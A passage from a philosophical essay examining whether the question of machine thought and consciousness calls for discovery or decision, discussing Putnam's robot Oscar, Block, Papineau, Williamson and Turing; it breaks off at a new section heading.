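Putnam needs this objection to succeed, because Oscar was designed to fit the theory. Yet Oscar also reports "pain" when the states that fit the theory would lead us to expect it. Putnam would have to say that Oscar's reports don't yet count. When a person tells us that she is in pain, we normally believe her unless we have a special reason not to, and Putnam thought this was a general convention of talking with other people. On his view, we have to know whether Oscar is somebody we talk with before we can treat what he says as a report.

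### The robots' own robots

The oldest view is that Oscar may or may not be conscious and that we can never know. In the religious version, God could have given Oscar a soul, but physics would explain Oscar's movements equally well if he had none. People who hold the secular version replace "soul" with "mind" and add that each of us knows from our own case what it would be for Oscar to be in pain.

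Putnam calls this the "know-nothing" view. He objects that it makes other people's consciousness just as uncertain as Oscar's. Its defenders usually say that we can infer other people's feelings by analogy with our own, but an analogy is weak evidence when nobody can independently check the conclusion.

Putnam also doubts that understanding a sentence guarantees that it is true or false. We all understand "The present King of France is bald," but since France has no king, he thinks the sentence is neither true nor false as we ordinarily use it, although we could adopt a convention that made it false. We also understand "Oscar is in pain," and we can even picture what it would be like to be Oscar. But when I try, I imagine looking down and seeing bright metal feet, which is how things would look to a human being who took himself for a robot. This doesn't show that there is a fact about how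 things are for Oscar.

Putnam argues for this view by returning to the community of robots and supposing that they build robots of their own, called ROBOTS, which they regard as mere machines. A robot philosopher asks whether ROBOTS have "sensations". It knows exactly how a ROBOT works, physically and psychologically, and can picture itself with a ROBOT's body. It concludes that ROBOTS may or may not have sensations, and that no robot will ever find out.

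Putnam thinks that we can see the robot philosopher's mistake from the outside. It already knows everything anyone could reasonably ask about the ROBOT. It believes in a further, hidden fact only because its question is grammatical and it can imagine both answers. Putnam says that we are in exactly the same position with respect to robots, so we have no more reason than the robot philosopher to believe in a hidden fact.

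The robot philosopher can choose whether to treat ROBOTS as members of its own linguistic community or as machines. If it accepts them, it can find out whether a particular ROBOT is conscious in the same way as it would with another robot, perhaps by speaking to it and seeing whether it answers. If it rejects them, nothing counts as a ROBOT's being conscious. Until it chooses, "ROBOTS are conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam says the same about us and Oscar, and concludes that the question whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery".

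The story of the ROBOTS may not convince anyone who believes in the hidden fact, because she can accept everything in it and keep her view, whether or not the robots are conscious. If they are conscious, the robot philosopher is asking the same question about ROBOTS as we ask about Oscar, and anyone who thinks our question has a hidden answer will think the robot's question has one too. If they are not conscious, their word "sensation" may stand only for a state that plays a certain part in their behaviour, and their question about ROBOTS may well be empty. Even then, our question about Oscar need not be empty, since we have sensations and know what we are asking about.

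Putnam can still ask her for a reason to believe in the hidden fact. He grants that robots may have properties that are unknown to physics and that we can't detect, and says only that nobody has given the slightest reason to think they do. The challenge is fair, but a believer who couldn't meet it would have an unsupported opinion that might still be true.

### From failed arguments to no answer

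At the end of the paper, Putnam argues that nobody has shown that we must say that robots are conscious, that they aren't, or that we can't tell. He concludes from these failures that the question about Oscar has no correct answer.

Put like this, the inference looks poor. A detective who can't make a case against any of her suspects should not conclude that nobody committed the burglary. Hensel calls a similar step in Putnam's reasoning a "non sequitur". Even if answering the question involves some decision and the arguments on both sides have so far been inconclusive, it doesn't follow that nothing is left to discuss rationally.

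A detective may be unable to answer a question because he is missing a fact, but Putnam tries to give us all the facts about his imagined robot, Oscar, including how Oscar is built and how his mind works, or seems to work. If we have all the facts, know what our words mean and still can't answer the question, it is reasonable to suspect that the meanings of the words don't settle it and that we have to decide how to apply them.

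We could still have missed an answer in two ways. The description of Oscar might leave something out, though Putnam argues that it doesn't, mainly through the story of the ROBOTS. Or the meaning of "conscious" might settle the question in a way that is hard to see, just as the definition of a prime number settles that 1,007 is not prime (it is 19 times 53), though most of us would hesitate before saying so. Putnam examined only a handful of arguments about what "conscious" and "alive" require, and a better one may exist.

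Hensel believes that Putnam had a better argument available. If psychology describes something real, and Oscar obeys the same psychological laws as we do, then he has the same psychological states. Consciousness is surely one of them, so Oscar is conscious and we have nothing to decide.

Putnam could answer that he had defined psychology so that its laws might apply to something unconscious. That would save him from contradicting himself, but it is awkward because his own examples of what psychological laws are about include preference, belief and sensation. If a complete science of human psychology covers all these, he needs to explain why it would leave out whether anyone is conscious. In an autobiographical note that Hensel quotes, Putnam later said that the 1964 talk contained an error, and that by 1967 he had come to regard whether an automaton could be conscious as a factual question.

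### Copeland on artefacts that think

Copeland concludes by a different route that whether an artefact thinks is for us to decide. The chapter in which he proposed the amended test ends with a section called "Decision time".

The view that the remaining question calls for a decision is easier to believe about thinking than about pain. We learn the word "think" from people, who hold conversations, solve problems and change their minds, but who also have bodies, childhoods and desires. A machine might do all that people do in conversation and problem-solving, and even change its mind, without having any of these other features. Nobody had to consider such a case while the word was taking shape, so its meaning may not settle whether the machine thinks, and we may have to decide whether to apply the word.

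Unlike Putnam, Copeland asks about thinking and treats whether thought requires consciousness as a separate question. Someone could therefore agree with him that we must decide whether a machine thinks, and still believe there is a fact about whether it can suffer. Putnam uses "conscious" so broadly that his position rules out this combination.

The machines also differ in that Oscar matches us psychologically in every respect, whereas a machine might pass the amended test by methods quite unlike ours, as long as they were the right sort. We may have to study such a machine for years before we know enough to decide. Copeland rules out the lookup-table machine, so he can't believe that every artefact needs a decision. We need one only for artefacts that our present use of the word neither includes nor excludes.

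### Giving robots the vote

The *Journal of Philosophy* followed Putnam's paper with a summary of a reply, *Mere Robots and Others*, by the American philosopher Rogers Albritton. Albritton begins with a remark of Wittgenstein's about another human being: "I am not of the opinion that he has a soul." Wittgenstein meant that we treat our friends as having minds without first collecting evidence that they do. Albritton thought something like this was right, and that Putnam's main lesson about other people's minds was therefore right too. But he thought Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote".

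Albritton had doubts about Oscar from the start. The claim that a robot could be psychologically isomorphic to us presupposes a good deal about human beings. There may be no laws of human psychology that a machine could share. Albritton also found it neither clear nor plausible that physics and chemistry could explain every action that psychology explains. If he was right, Putnam had drawn a conclusion about robots from a case that may not be possible.

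Suppose, though, that it is possible, and that an isomorphic robot stands in front of us and "talks" incessantly. Albritton did not doubt that we might "helplessly" accept it as one of us. The word "helplessly" is a problem for Putnam's view that the question calls for a decision, because people don't usually decide to treat somebody as a person. They answer when she speaks, and feel awkward if they have interrupted her. Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy with ELIZA without, as far as anyone knows, deciding whether it had a mind. If we came to accept robots in this way, we would not have decided to, and we might never have weighed the reasons for and against it.

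### Who decides, and on what grounds

Putnam is not quite consistent about who makes the decision. He has a robot ask, "Do I treat ROBOTS as fellow members of my linguistic community", as though each individual could choose, but when he discusses human beings he speaks of a decision on "our" part. If the choice is individual, Oscar might be conscious according to one person and not according to another, and neither would be wrong. A shared choice avoids this, but a linguistic community has no formal procedure for making one. Its members talk in one way or another, and sometimes a court or a parliament has to rule on a particular question, such as whether anybody may own Oscar.

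It is also unclear whether Oscar gets a say in the decision. Putnam expected that robots might one day argue, "we are alive; we are conscious!", and that their civil rights might become a political issue much sooner than anyone supposed. Oscar should take part in the community's decisions if he already belongs to it, but if he doesn't, others will decide without him whether he belongs.

Another worry is that a free choice might let in anything at all. Berk, in *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds*, asks what would stop us from extending consciousness to a fork or a pulley, and fears that the word would then mean nothing. This objection to Putnam is too hasty. The café manager has to decide whether the chicken wrap is a sandwich, but if she gave the sandwich discount on an umbrella, she would be misusing the word. A fork has no psychology, while Oscar has all of ours, and he is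 a hard case only because some of our ordinary criteria for consciousness clearly apply to him. But Berk is right that Putnam doesn't say where the hard cases stop. A robot with half of our psychology, or a machine that has only passed the Turing test, might or might not be one of them.

If we do have to choose, Putnam would rather include robots. He thought discriminating between two artificial beings because one has a soft body and the other a hard one was as silly as discriminating between people by skin colour. The comparison is a good argument against excluding Oscar for having a hard body, but a less convincing argument for including him. We know that racial discrimination hurts people whatever anybody has decided about them, whereas on Putnam's view there is no fact about whether exclusion hurts Oscar until we have decided.

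For the same reason, he can't recommend including Oscar as a precaution. Hensel mentions the principle that we should treat a robot as conscious until somebody proves otherwise. This is sensible if Oscar may be suffering without our knowing it. But if there is no fact about whether Oscar is conscious, nobody could ever prove otherwise, and the risk the principle is meant to guard against doesn't exist.

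Somebody might accept Oscar on grounds that don't depend on his feelings. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk suggested such grounds in a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot*. On one view, morality is a set of rules that each of us agrees to follow if others do, so a robot that could agree to the rules and keep them would deserve moral consideration even if it never felt anything. The essay's author was not persuaded. He replied that if the robots were merely dangerous and he had a chance to get rid of them all, it would not seem immoral to take it, whereas doing the same to a group of people would be genocide.

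### Whether a decision could be mistaken

On Putnam's view, once we have accepted robots into the community, we can still be mistaken about individual cases. We might believe that the robot Oscar is awake when he has run down, or that he is upset when he is pretending. The decision to accept robots can't be false, because it gives the sentence "Oscar is conscious" a truth value. We could criticise the decision only as we might criticise a new law, for example for being inconsistent or having bad effects.

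*Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* draws the line between words and facts in a different place. It treats whether to reserve "means what it says" for things that have feelings as a verbal matter, but whether a robot has feelings as a matter of fact. The essay imagines three generations of robots. The first has excellent detectors but no sensations, and registers cold without feeling it, as a thermostat does. The second can be in pain, because its electronics reproduce the patterns of activity that go with sensations in our neurons. The third can also feel remorse and wounded pride. The essay argues that after living with third-generation robots for a while, we would get angry with them and blame them as we do each other, and that this would be entirely proper because the robots have what causes such feelings in us.

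If this is right, a decision can be badly mistaken. People who lived with first-generation robots might become just as fond of them and accept them as fellow members of the community, but they would be wrong about what they had accepted. A society that sent third-generation robots into fires as if they were vacuum cleaners would be making a much worse mistake. Putnam would want to know how we can tell that the pattern of activity matters and the neurons don't. He asked the materialists the same question about P1 and P2. The essay replies only that reproducing the pattern is our "best shot" at producing sensations, which suggests that the answer is something to discover.

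Suppose that Oscar's descendants outnumber us and meet to decide whether humans are conscious. They know our anatomy and psychology in full but can't agree, so they decide by a large majority to treat us as machines. Putnam could join us in complaining that the decision was unkind or arbitrary. But most of us would want to go further and say that the robots were wrong, because a person with toothache is in pain whatever they decide. Putnam could reply that "Humans are conscious" is true in our language, and that the robots have only settled how to use a word in theirs. He would have to say this even though their language is English and they learnt the word from us.

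## The view that the remaining question still calls for discovery

Some people believe that a machine that has passed the Turing test either thinks or doesn't, and that we have not yet found out which. In their view, the question has an answer that doesn't depend on a vote, just as there seems to be a fact about whether someone has a toothache, however anyone votes.

Someone can hold this view without claiming to know the answer. She may be as unsure as Putnam or Copeland whether the machine thinks, and disagree with them only about why she is unsure.

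### The argument from being unable to tell

Suppose that a machine passes even the amended test. Its conversation passes for a human's, and it works out its replies in a way that could count as thinking. Some of us still hesitate to say that it does think. An opponent of decision can then argue as follows:

1. Careful and well-informed people cannot tell whether the machine thinks.
2. People can be in this position because the question has no answer, or because it has an answer and they don't know enough to find it.
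3. They might hesitate and disagree in either situation.
4. So their being unable to tell does not show that the question has no answer.
5. To conclude that we have to decide, we need a further premise: every relevant fact is already in, and those facts, together with the meaning of "think", fix no answer.
6. Passing the amended test does not establish that premise.
7. So the question may still be one of discovery.

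Being unable to tell whether a machine thinks is epistemic indeterminacy, which means we don't know the answer. The question calls for a decision only if there is semantic indeterminacy, which means the meaning of "think" leaves the answer open. Hensel made a related complaint when he accused Putnam of a non sequitur, but the argument applies to anyone who infers from our hesitation that we need to make a decision.

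Our hesitation is not evidence for or against the question having an answer, and the argument doesn't show that it has one. Anyone who believes it does also needs the premise that the facts and the meaning of "think" fix an answer.

Copeland would have to resist step 6. We can learn something from the amended test about how the machine produces its replies, but he stresses how little anyone knows about what goes on in our own brains. If thinking is whatever goes on in us when we come up with a good answer, we are still missing some of the relevant facts about people. We could know the machine's complete design and still be unable to say whether it does the same thing.

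The meanings of some words settle cases that nobody had in mind. The meaning of "think" may therefore settle whether a machine that passes the Turing test thinks, even though people formed the word when there were no such machines. That history is still a better reason than our hesitation for saying that we must decide the question rather than discover the answer.

### Gold, fool's gold and jade

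Two prospectors find a shiny yellow lump in a stream. One says it is gold, and the other says it is iron pyrites, or fool's gold. They can disagree even if both use the words correctly. A chemist can settle the matter, because gold is an element whose atoms each have 79 protons, while pyrites is a compound of iron and sulphur. The lump was pyrites before the chemist tested it, and it would have been pyrites in ancient Greece, where nobody knew about protons.

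Putnam himself explained how a word can work like this, most fully in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He was writing about natural-kind terms, words such as "gold", "water" and "tiger" for sorts of thing that occur in nature. They work as concepts do on Wheeler's reference-fixing model, so what counts as gold depends on an underlying nature we may know nothing about. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that Archimedes would have taken for gold because no test in his day could distinguish it from gold. On Putnam's view, Archimedes would have been wrong, and could have seen why if we had shown him our experiments.

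If "think" works like "gold", it applies to any machine in which the same sort of thing goes on as in us, even though nobody had conversing machines in mind when the word took on its meaning.

Jade, by contrast, turned out to be two kinds of stone. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that some of what people called jade was nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron, and some was jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium. The two look and feel much alike, but they share no chemical nature that would make them both jade. A chemist could tell someone everything about a jadeite bracelet without answering whether it was *really* jade. English speakers could have reserved the word for nephrite, but they went on using it for both.

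A carver in 1800 might reasonably have expected jade, like gold, to have a single nature for chemists to find. Chemists later discovered that the word covered two different minerals, which left a choice about how to use it. We may be in the carver's position with thinking. Scientists might find that one process underlies everything we call thinking in people, and we could then look for it in machines. Or they might find two or three unrelated processes, only one of which the machine shares. We would then have to choose how to use the word, but we would know the options. It may therefore be too early to say whether the question about the machine calls for a decision.

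Some choices about words require no scientific discovery. *Can Machines Think* gives the example of an inventor who builds a vehicle halfway between a motor-car and a motor-cycle, kept upright by a gyroscope. We would simply give it a new name. The article suggests doing the same for a device that simulates people's outward behaviour without "duplicating our internal behaviour". But the vehicle is easy to classify because anyone can look under it and see how it works. Before giving the device its new name, we would have to find out whether it duplicates what goes on inside us, which is a large part of what we wanted to know.

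### Whether "think" is a word like "gold"

Harnad holds that thinking is an internal state that each of us recognises in our own case, and that it has signs in the brain that scientists could observe if they knew which to look for. He says thinking is "already ostensively defined", meaning that we can fix what the word stands for by pointing to examples, here our own experience of thinking. People once fixed what "gold" stood for in much the same way, by pointing to nuggets whose nature they didn't know. Harnad therefore complains that Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether they can do what thinkers do.

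Pointing to an example may not be enough to give a word a clear meaning, though. Suppose I hold up a wedding ring and introduce a word for "anything of the same kind as this". The ring is gold, but it is also metal, jewellery and a circle, so my word has no clear meaning until I indicate which kind I mean. When I plan a shopping trip, cells in my brain are active, something in me weighs up the shops and the bus times, and I am conscious of doing it. In people these things go together, so we have hardly ever needed to say which of them we mean by "thinking". A machine might weigh up the shops and the bus times without brain cells, and we don't know whether it would be conscious.

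We also call many different things thinking, such as multiplying, daydreaming, trying to remember a name and changing one's mind about a friend. These may have no more in common underneath than the two minerals do. Hensel allows for something like this when he says that psychology might end up as several theories. Some mental states, such as pain, hunger and fear, may be more biological, and others, such as envy and rational reflection, more abstract, with different laws for each. If so, a machine might turn out to share our capacity for rational reflection but have nothing like our hunger. Both findings would be discoveries. Someone who then asked whether the machine thinks "in general" might be asking a question like the one about the jadeite bracelet.

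The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein would have rejected the comparison with chemistry. *Empirical Investigations*, by Livengood and Sytsma, recounts that he compared "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?" People are inclined to answer that a machine can't have toothache, but not because they have examined many machines. Wittgenstein thought that asking whether a machine could think was quite unlike asking whether one could liquefy a gas, which engineers answered by building a machine that did. If he was right that the difficulty comes from how we use words, no discovery about the brain would remove it. But people were once just as sure that whales were fish, and they changed their minds when they learnt more about whales.

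### Putnam's later hypothesis

By 1967, Putnam had come to regard the question about robots as a factual one, and he was suggesting that mental states are *functional states*, which are defined by their causes and effects. For example, a machine that sells drinks for two coins is in a state we might call "half paid" after it receives one coin. The state is "half paid" because a first coin puts the machine into it and a second coin then makes the machine deliver a drink. The machine would be half paid whether it recorded the first coin with a lever, a magnet or a chip.

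Putnam's account of pain is much more complicated, but it has the same form. He starts with a *probabilistic automaton*, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities depending on its present state and what it senses. A table lists all these probabilities, and the table describes the system's functional organisation. As Hensel sets it out, the hypothesis has four parts:

1. Every creature that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
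2. Every such creature has a certain kind of functional organisation, and to have it is to be able to feel pain.
3. No such creature consists of parts that each have this kind of organisation themselves.
4. A creature with this organisation is in pain exactly when some of the signals from its senses belong to a particular set.

Nearly everything satisfies the first condition under some description, so it rules out very little. The second and fourth conditions are the important ones. Putnam was proposing a research programme, and he left future scientists to identify the kind of organisation and the signals involved.

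Putnam considered his view of pain an empirical hypothesis because it had a rival, the view that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If the rival is right, an octopus, whose nervous system is very different from ours, can feel pain only if it can be in the same physical state as we are when we are in pain. Putnam thought we were more likely to share an organisation with the octopus than a chemical state. Hensel cites William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who pointed out that neuroscientists identify the same brain regions in different species and use findings about cats or marmosets to support claims about people. So the physical states of different animals may be more alike than Putnam supposed.

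If Putnam's hypothesis is true, we don't have to decide whether to count Oscar as conscious, because he has the same organisation as we do. Putnam later wrote that on this view a robot with a human being's program "would ipso facto be conscious". Passing a Turing test doesn't show that a machine has this organisation, because many kinds of organisation might produce the same conversation. We would first have to find out which kind of organisation human thinking depends on, and then whether the machine has it.

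The third condition shows how hard it is to test such a hypothesis. Putnam included it so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. Block had a similar worry about an artificial body controlled by a billion people, who reproduce the functional organisation of one human mind by sending each other radio messages. Most of us doubt that such a crowd would itself feel pain. But Block also imagined aliens much smaller than elementary particles, who build spacecraft that behave exactly like our chemical elements. A traveller who spends years in their part of the universe gradually becomes made of these spacecraft. She would surely still feel pain if she stubbed her toe, but if the aliens can feel pain too, Putnam's third condition implies that she can't. Hensel regards the condition as ad hoc and would drop it.

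No experiment could show which of these imaginary beings feels pain, so we judge the cases by what seems plausible and adjust the hypothesis to fit. The real evidence has a similar weakness. An octopus is evidence for Putnam's view over his rival's only if we already believe that it feels pain, and nobody can use Oscar as evidence without first knowing whether he is conscious. Gold was easier to investigate because chemists could study a lump without first deciding whether it was gold.

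Putnam remembered his 1964 talk as a brief retreat from a position he had held since 1960. Hensel doubts this, since Putnam called the puzzles about mind and body "wholly linguistic and logical in character" in his 1960 paper. Hensel thinks Putnam held the decision view until 1967, defended the factual hypothesis for about six years, and was criticising it by 1973. Giving up the hypothesis did not commit Putnam to returning to his earlier view, because a question can still have a factual answer after one proposed answer is withdrawn.

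### When the description is complete

On his 1964 view, Putnam could reply to the argument in steps that the missing premise is true of Oscar, whose full description he had stipulated. This reply doesn't help with real machines, since nobody has a full description of one. But if it works for Oscar, it would at least show that research must eventually run out of things to discover.

A complete description of Oscar may not be enough, however. If the prospectors had a list of every atom in their lump, with the number of protons in each, before anyone knew what nuggets of gold have in common, they would know everything about the lump but still couldn't tell whether it was gold. Similarly, we can't tell whether Oscar has what we have until we know what we have. Putnam could extend his stipulation and give us a complete description of human beings too. A complete description of the nuggets would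 be enough for the prospectors, who could compare them with the lump and find the relevant difference. But comparing Oscar with us would only show that he is like us in organisation and unlike us in material, which we already knew.

Anyone who thinks the remaining question calls for discovery must then say that there is a further fact about which likeness matters. Putnam objects that such a fact would not help explain anything Oscar does, and that no observation could reveal it.

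A fact can be real even if nobody can detect it. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, though nobody will ever know the number. Putnam could answer that somebody standing next to Caesar could have counted them, but nobody standing next to Oscar could check his feelings. A defender of this view will reply that Oscar himself, and only he, could know. But his report couldn't settle the question for anyone else, because he would give the same report whether or not he was conscious.

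Rakover (2023), in *Is a Conscious Robot a Scientific Hypothesis or Just a Faith?*, argues that a robot could imitate human behaviour perfectly without being conscious, and concludes that the idea of a conscious robot is a matter of faith, not a scientific hypothesis. If behaviour is our only evidence, he has a point about what scientists can test. But if perfect imitation can't show that a robot is conscious, it can't show that the robot isn't, so anyone who denies that robots could be conscious also relies on faith. There could still be a fact about whether a robot is conscious, even if scientists can't test for it.

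If Oscar is in pain, that matters to him, even if it makes no difference to anybody's predictions. This is a strong reason to want to know whether he is in pain, but it is not evidence that the question has an answer.

### Block's harder problem

Block considered a case almost exactly like Oscar's and drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), he used it to pose a second problem alongside the familiar "hard problem" of explaining how brain activity gives rise to experience. He says this second problem is more about what we can know. It is closely tied to the problem of other minds, and would never occur to someone who had no idea that other people existed.

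His example is Commander Data, an android from the television series *Star Trek*. Like Oscar, Data has states that relate to each other and to his behaviour as ours do, but only at the level of detail that common sense describes. His brain is made of silicon chips and may work quite differently at a more detailed level.

We can judge that another person is conscious without knowing whether consciousness depends on the pattern of her states or on what her brain is made of, because she is like us in both respects. Data is like us only in the pattern of his states, so to know whether he is conscious, we would need to know which likeness matters. We can't learn that from studying people, because in people the two always go together. Block worries that we can't even conceive of what would give us good reason to believe that Data is conscious, or that he isn't.

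Suppose that, as an experiment, surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with silicon chips a few at a time, and asked her after each operation whether a pinprick still hurt. If every chip did exactly what the old neuron did, she would keep reporting pain whether or not she still felt anything. The surgeons would therefore learn only that the chips worked.

Block's problem arises for people who hold the common beliefs that experience is real and more than its role in producing behaviour, and that it has an underlying nature that science could describe. Together these beliefs make it natural to think that Data either is or isn't conscious, but they don't suggest any way to find out. Block leaves the question open and does not conclude that it has no answer.

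So Block offers a way to hold that the question may have an answer even if we could never find it. He gives much less support to the hope that somebody will find it. His case is also about consciousness, so the problem it raises affects thinking only if thought requires experience. Harnad believes it does, but Turing did not want to assume so. If thinking only requires states that work as beliefs and plans do, then Data plainly thinks, whatever his brain is made of.

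### Papineau's case that there is no fact

The British philosopher David Papineau would say that Block is looking for something that isn't there. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau expects scientists to tell us many exciting things about consciousness, but he does not think they will be able to say exactly which material property being in pain is. He attributes this to our concepts, which he says "are vague in certain crucial respects", rather than to any hidden fact about nature.

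Papineau considers a being much like Data, a silicon double with the same structure as a human being in pain. When a person is in pain, her brain is in a certain physical state and has a certain structure that silicon could share. We learnt to apply the word "pain" to people, who have both, and nothing we have said or done with the word so far has tied it to one rather than the other. Papineau therefore concludes that there is no fact about whether the silicon double is in pain.

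Papineau's argument for the decision view is better than the one Putnam gave in 1964. Putnam inferred from the failure of other people's arguments that there was no answer. Papineau explains *why* there would be no answer, which supplies the premise missing from step 5. A critic can't dismiss his argument by pointing out that we might just be ignorant.

She could object that Papineau's argument gives the wrong result for gold. The nuggets that people pointed to in ancient Greece were alike in their atoms, colour and weight, and nobody had said which of these the word depended on. Yet pyrites still wasn't gold. Papineau could reasonably reply that the number of protons explains gold's other properties, so it was the natural thing for the word to depend on. For the word "pain" there are two good candidates. The structure explains why people in pain wince and take aspirin, and the neurons explain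 how a human brain comes to have that structure. If scientists found that one of these explained far more than the other, Papineau's case would be weaker.

Brown and Papineau extend the idea in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*. Illusionists say that consciousness, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist, while many physicalists say it exists and is physical. Both sides think that everything in the world is physical, so they agree completely about what the world contains. Brown and Papineau argue that there is no fact about which side is right.

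The most natural objection is that experience doesn't seem vague in this way. We can accept that a man is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and we don't expect scientists to discover which he really is. But most of us assume that a snail either feels something or doesn't, and we hope that scientists will one day find out which. It is very hard to imagine there being no fact about whether the silicon double is in agony.

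Papineau thinks we feel this way because we mistake two ways of thinking about one thing for two things. We can think of pain as something we feel or as a state of the brain, just as we can think of the same liquid as water or as H<sub>2</sub>O. Once we imagine that pain is something extra that the brain produces, it seems obvious that it must be either present or absent. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor was not satisfied with this diagnosis. Reviewing Papineau's *Thinking about Consciousness* in the *London Review of Books*, he observed that the intuition doesn't go away when someone points out the confusion. This worried him because the case of water and H<sub>2</sub>O feels quite different.

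Fodor is right that the intuition is stubborn, but it may still be wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after we have measured them. Hensel likewise believes that even committed materialists keep a "vestige of dualism" that affects their judgements. So the feeling that there must be an answer about the silicon double is weak evidence that there is one.

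Papineau's view is easier to accept for thinking than for pain. Few people mind saying that a dog who waits by the door at six o'clock is partly thinking and partly following a habit. If "think" is this vague, a machine could be a borderline case, with no hidden fact that would settle whether it thinks.

### Williamson's hidden boundaries

Even a vague word may leave no gap for us to fill. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot find. There is a precise number of hairs, he thought, at which a balding man becomes bald. This sounds incredible, but he had an argument against the alternative. Suppose somebody says that "The machine thinks" is neither true nor false:

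1. "The machine thinks" is true if and only if the machine thinks.
2. "The machine thinks" is false if and only if the machine does not think.
3. The sentence is not true, so by step 1 the machine does not think.
4. The sentence is not false, so by step 2 it is not the case that the machine does not think.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. If the argument is sound, Putnam could not say, as he did about Oscar, that a meaningful sentence has no truth value until we make a decision.

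Williamson also had to explain why nobody can find these boundaries. His answer was that knowledge needs a margin for error, and there isn't one close to a boundary. Suppose the boundary for "bald" is at exactly 3,000 hairs, so a man with 2,999 is bald. The boundary depends on how millions of people use the word, and if they had used it very slightly differently, it might have been at 2,990. Someone who calls the man bald is right, but she could so easily have been wrong that she doesn't *know* he is bald.

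If "think" has a hidden boundary of this kind, a machine near that boundary either thinks or doesn't, but we can't know which. The vagueness Papineau describes would then be another source of ignorance.

Many philosophers do not accept this. Some reject step 1 or step 2 for sentences in the unclear area, and Putnam could appeal to his sentence about the present King of France to do the same. Others say that a sentence with a vague word is true only if it would be true however we sensibly made the word precise. On that view, "The machine thinks or it doesn't" is true because it holds wherever we draw the line, but neither half is true on its own. This second group can keep the logic Williamson wanted without accepting his hidden boundaries, though they must give up the simple account of truth in steps 1 and 2.

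Williamson's view, even if true, would also disappoint someone who hoped to discover whether the machine thinks. What we couldn't know would be where our use of the word "thinks" happens to put the boundary. Anyone who cares about the machine is unlikely to worry about this, because we could know everything about the machine, including how it felt to be the machine if it felt like anything, and still not know where the boundary is.

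### What more research could do

Much of what we don't yet know about machines can be studied by ordinary research. For example, we may not know whether a chatbot keeps track of what its user believes, or how a person chooses her next word. The answers might change our minds about whether the chatbot thinks, and as long as that is so, it makes sense to keep looking before we decide.

Other ignorance might remain after all possible research. If Block is right to worry that nothing could count as evidence about whether Data is conscious, Data may be conscious without anyone else ever knowing. We would also be unable to know where Williamson's boundaries lie, though for a different reason. In both cases an answer exists but no inquiry could find it, so neither is strictly a question of discovery as defined earlier. If Putnam or Papineau is right, we are not ignorant of anything, because there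 is no answer.

Research has probably stopped helping once two people agree on all the findings about a machine and about human beings, and neither can think of a further finding that would change her mind. But they can't tell whether the question has an answer they will never know or no answer at all. To settle that, they need an argument about what their words mean and what makes a sentence true, and Block, Papineau and Williamson show that such arguments can reach very different conclusions.

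We know too little about today's machines, and about ourselves, to say that we have every relevant fact. So the argument in steps succeeds against the claim that we must decide *now* because we can't tell, but it is much weaker against the claim that we will probably have to decide in the end.

### Turing's empirical claim

Turing may have thought he was making a factual claim. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, reads him as a realist who believed the mind has a mechanism that exists regardless of what anyone says about it. On this reading, Turing conjectured that the human mind and brain are such a mechanism and meant to build a digital copy of it. "There will be a thinking machine" was a bold hypothesis that engineers would confirm by building one.

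Turing's plans for a machine that learns support this view. He knew that a digital computer with enough memory and a suitable program can imitate any machine that does a single job. But he did not think this was enough for conversation, because a machine that only obeyed instructions would lack what he called "initiative". The machine would have to learn as a child does, and finding out whether it could be taught this way meant trying it.

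Gonçalves also describes a part of Turing's position that looks more like a decision. He uses "think<sub>1</sub>" for whatever human beings do and "think<sub>2</sub>" for whatever would allow a machine to talk as well as they do. According to Gonçalves, Turing argued that nobody knew what think<sub>1</sub> really was or how different think<sub>2</sub> would be, so it would not be nonsense to call both thinking. Turing used the hypothesis that such a machine could exist to justify extending the word "thinking" to it.

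But a reason that depends on our ignorance may not last. If scientists discovered that think<sub>1</sub> is nothing like think<sub>2</sub>, we might want to stop using the same word for both. A realist should accept this possibility, but it is harder to reconcile with Turing's remark about our own state of mind, on which Proudfoot based her reading of him. Turing may have been a realist about the mechanism and still believed that calling it intelligent was partly up to us.

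### Deciding how to treat a machine

People use "decide" both for judging whether something is true and for making it true, which can obscure the difference between these views. A jury that decides a man is guilty can be wrong, since its verdict sends him to prison but doesn't make him the burglar. His parents couldn't have been wrong in that way when they decided to call him Arthur, because their decision made that his name.

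Putnam thinks that deciding how to treat robots like Oscar also gives "Oscar is conscious" a truth value, much as naming a child makes it true that the child has that name. Someone who thinks the question calls for discovery can agree that we must decide how to treat Oscar, and may even agree that we must do it soon. She denies only that our treatment of him makes it true that he is conscious.

Many decisions about how to treat something don't settle whether it thinks or feels. The law treats a company as a person that can own a warehouse and sue its suppliers, and no court has had to ask whether the company has feelings. If a parliament gave a machine the same status, and even forbade anyone to insult it or switch it off, we would know no more than before about whether it thinks.

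We might also change what the word means, as Putnam would have preferred to do with "conscious". If everybody agreed to use "think" for any machine that passes the Turing test, "This machine thinks" would be true of such a machine in the new sense. Similarly, if everybody agreed to call a dog's tail a leg, "Dogs have five legs" would be true, though dogs would not have changed. But the agreement would not tell us whether the machine thinks in the old sense.

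Someone who thinks the question calls for discovery can, unlike Putnam, recommend treating a machine well as a precaution, and she has reason for regret if she later learns that she was cruel to it. A cook who can't identify a mushroom is likewise sensible to throw it away, even if it was edible.

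## Whether the ordinary meaning of "think" leaves the question open

Putnam and Copeland hold that we must decide whether a machine thinks. They can be right only if the current meaning of "think" leaves the question open even when we know all the facts. We would have nothing to decide if the word already excluded machines, as "bachelor" excludes husbands, or if it already applied to any machine that does certain things, though most of us may not have noticed.

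### Wittgenstein on toothache and the number 3

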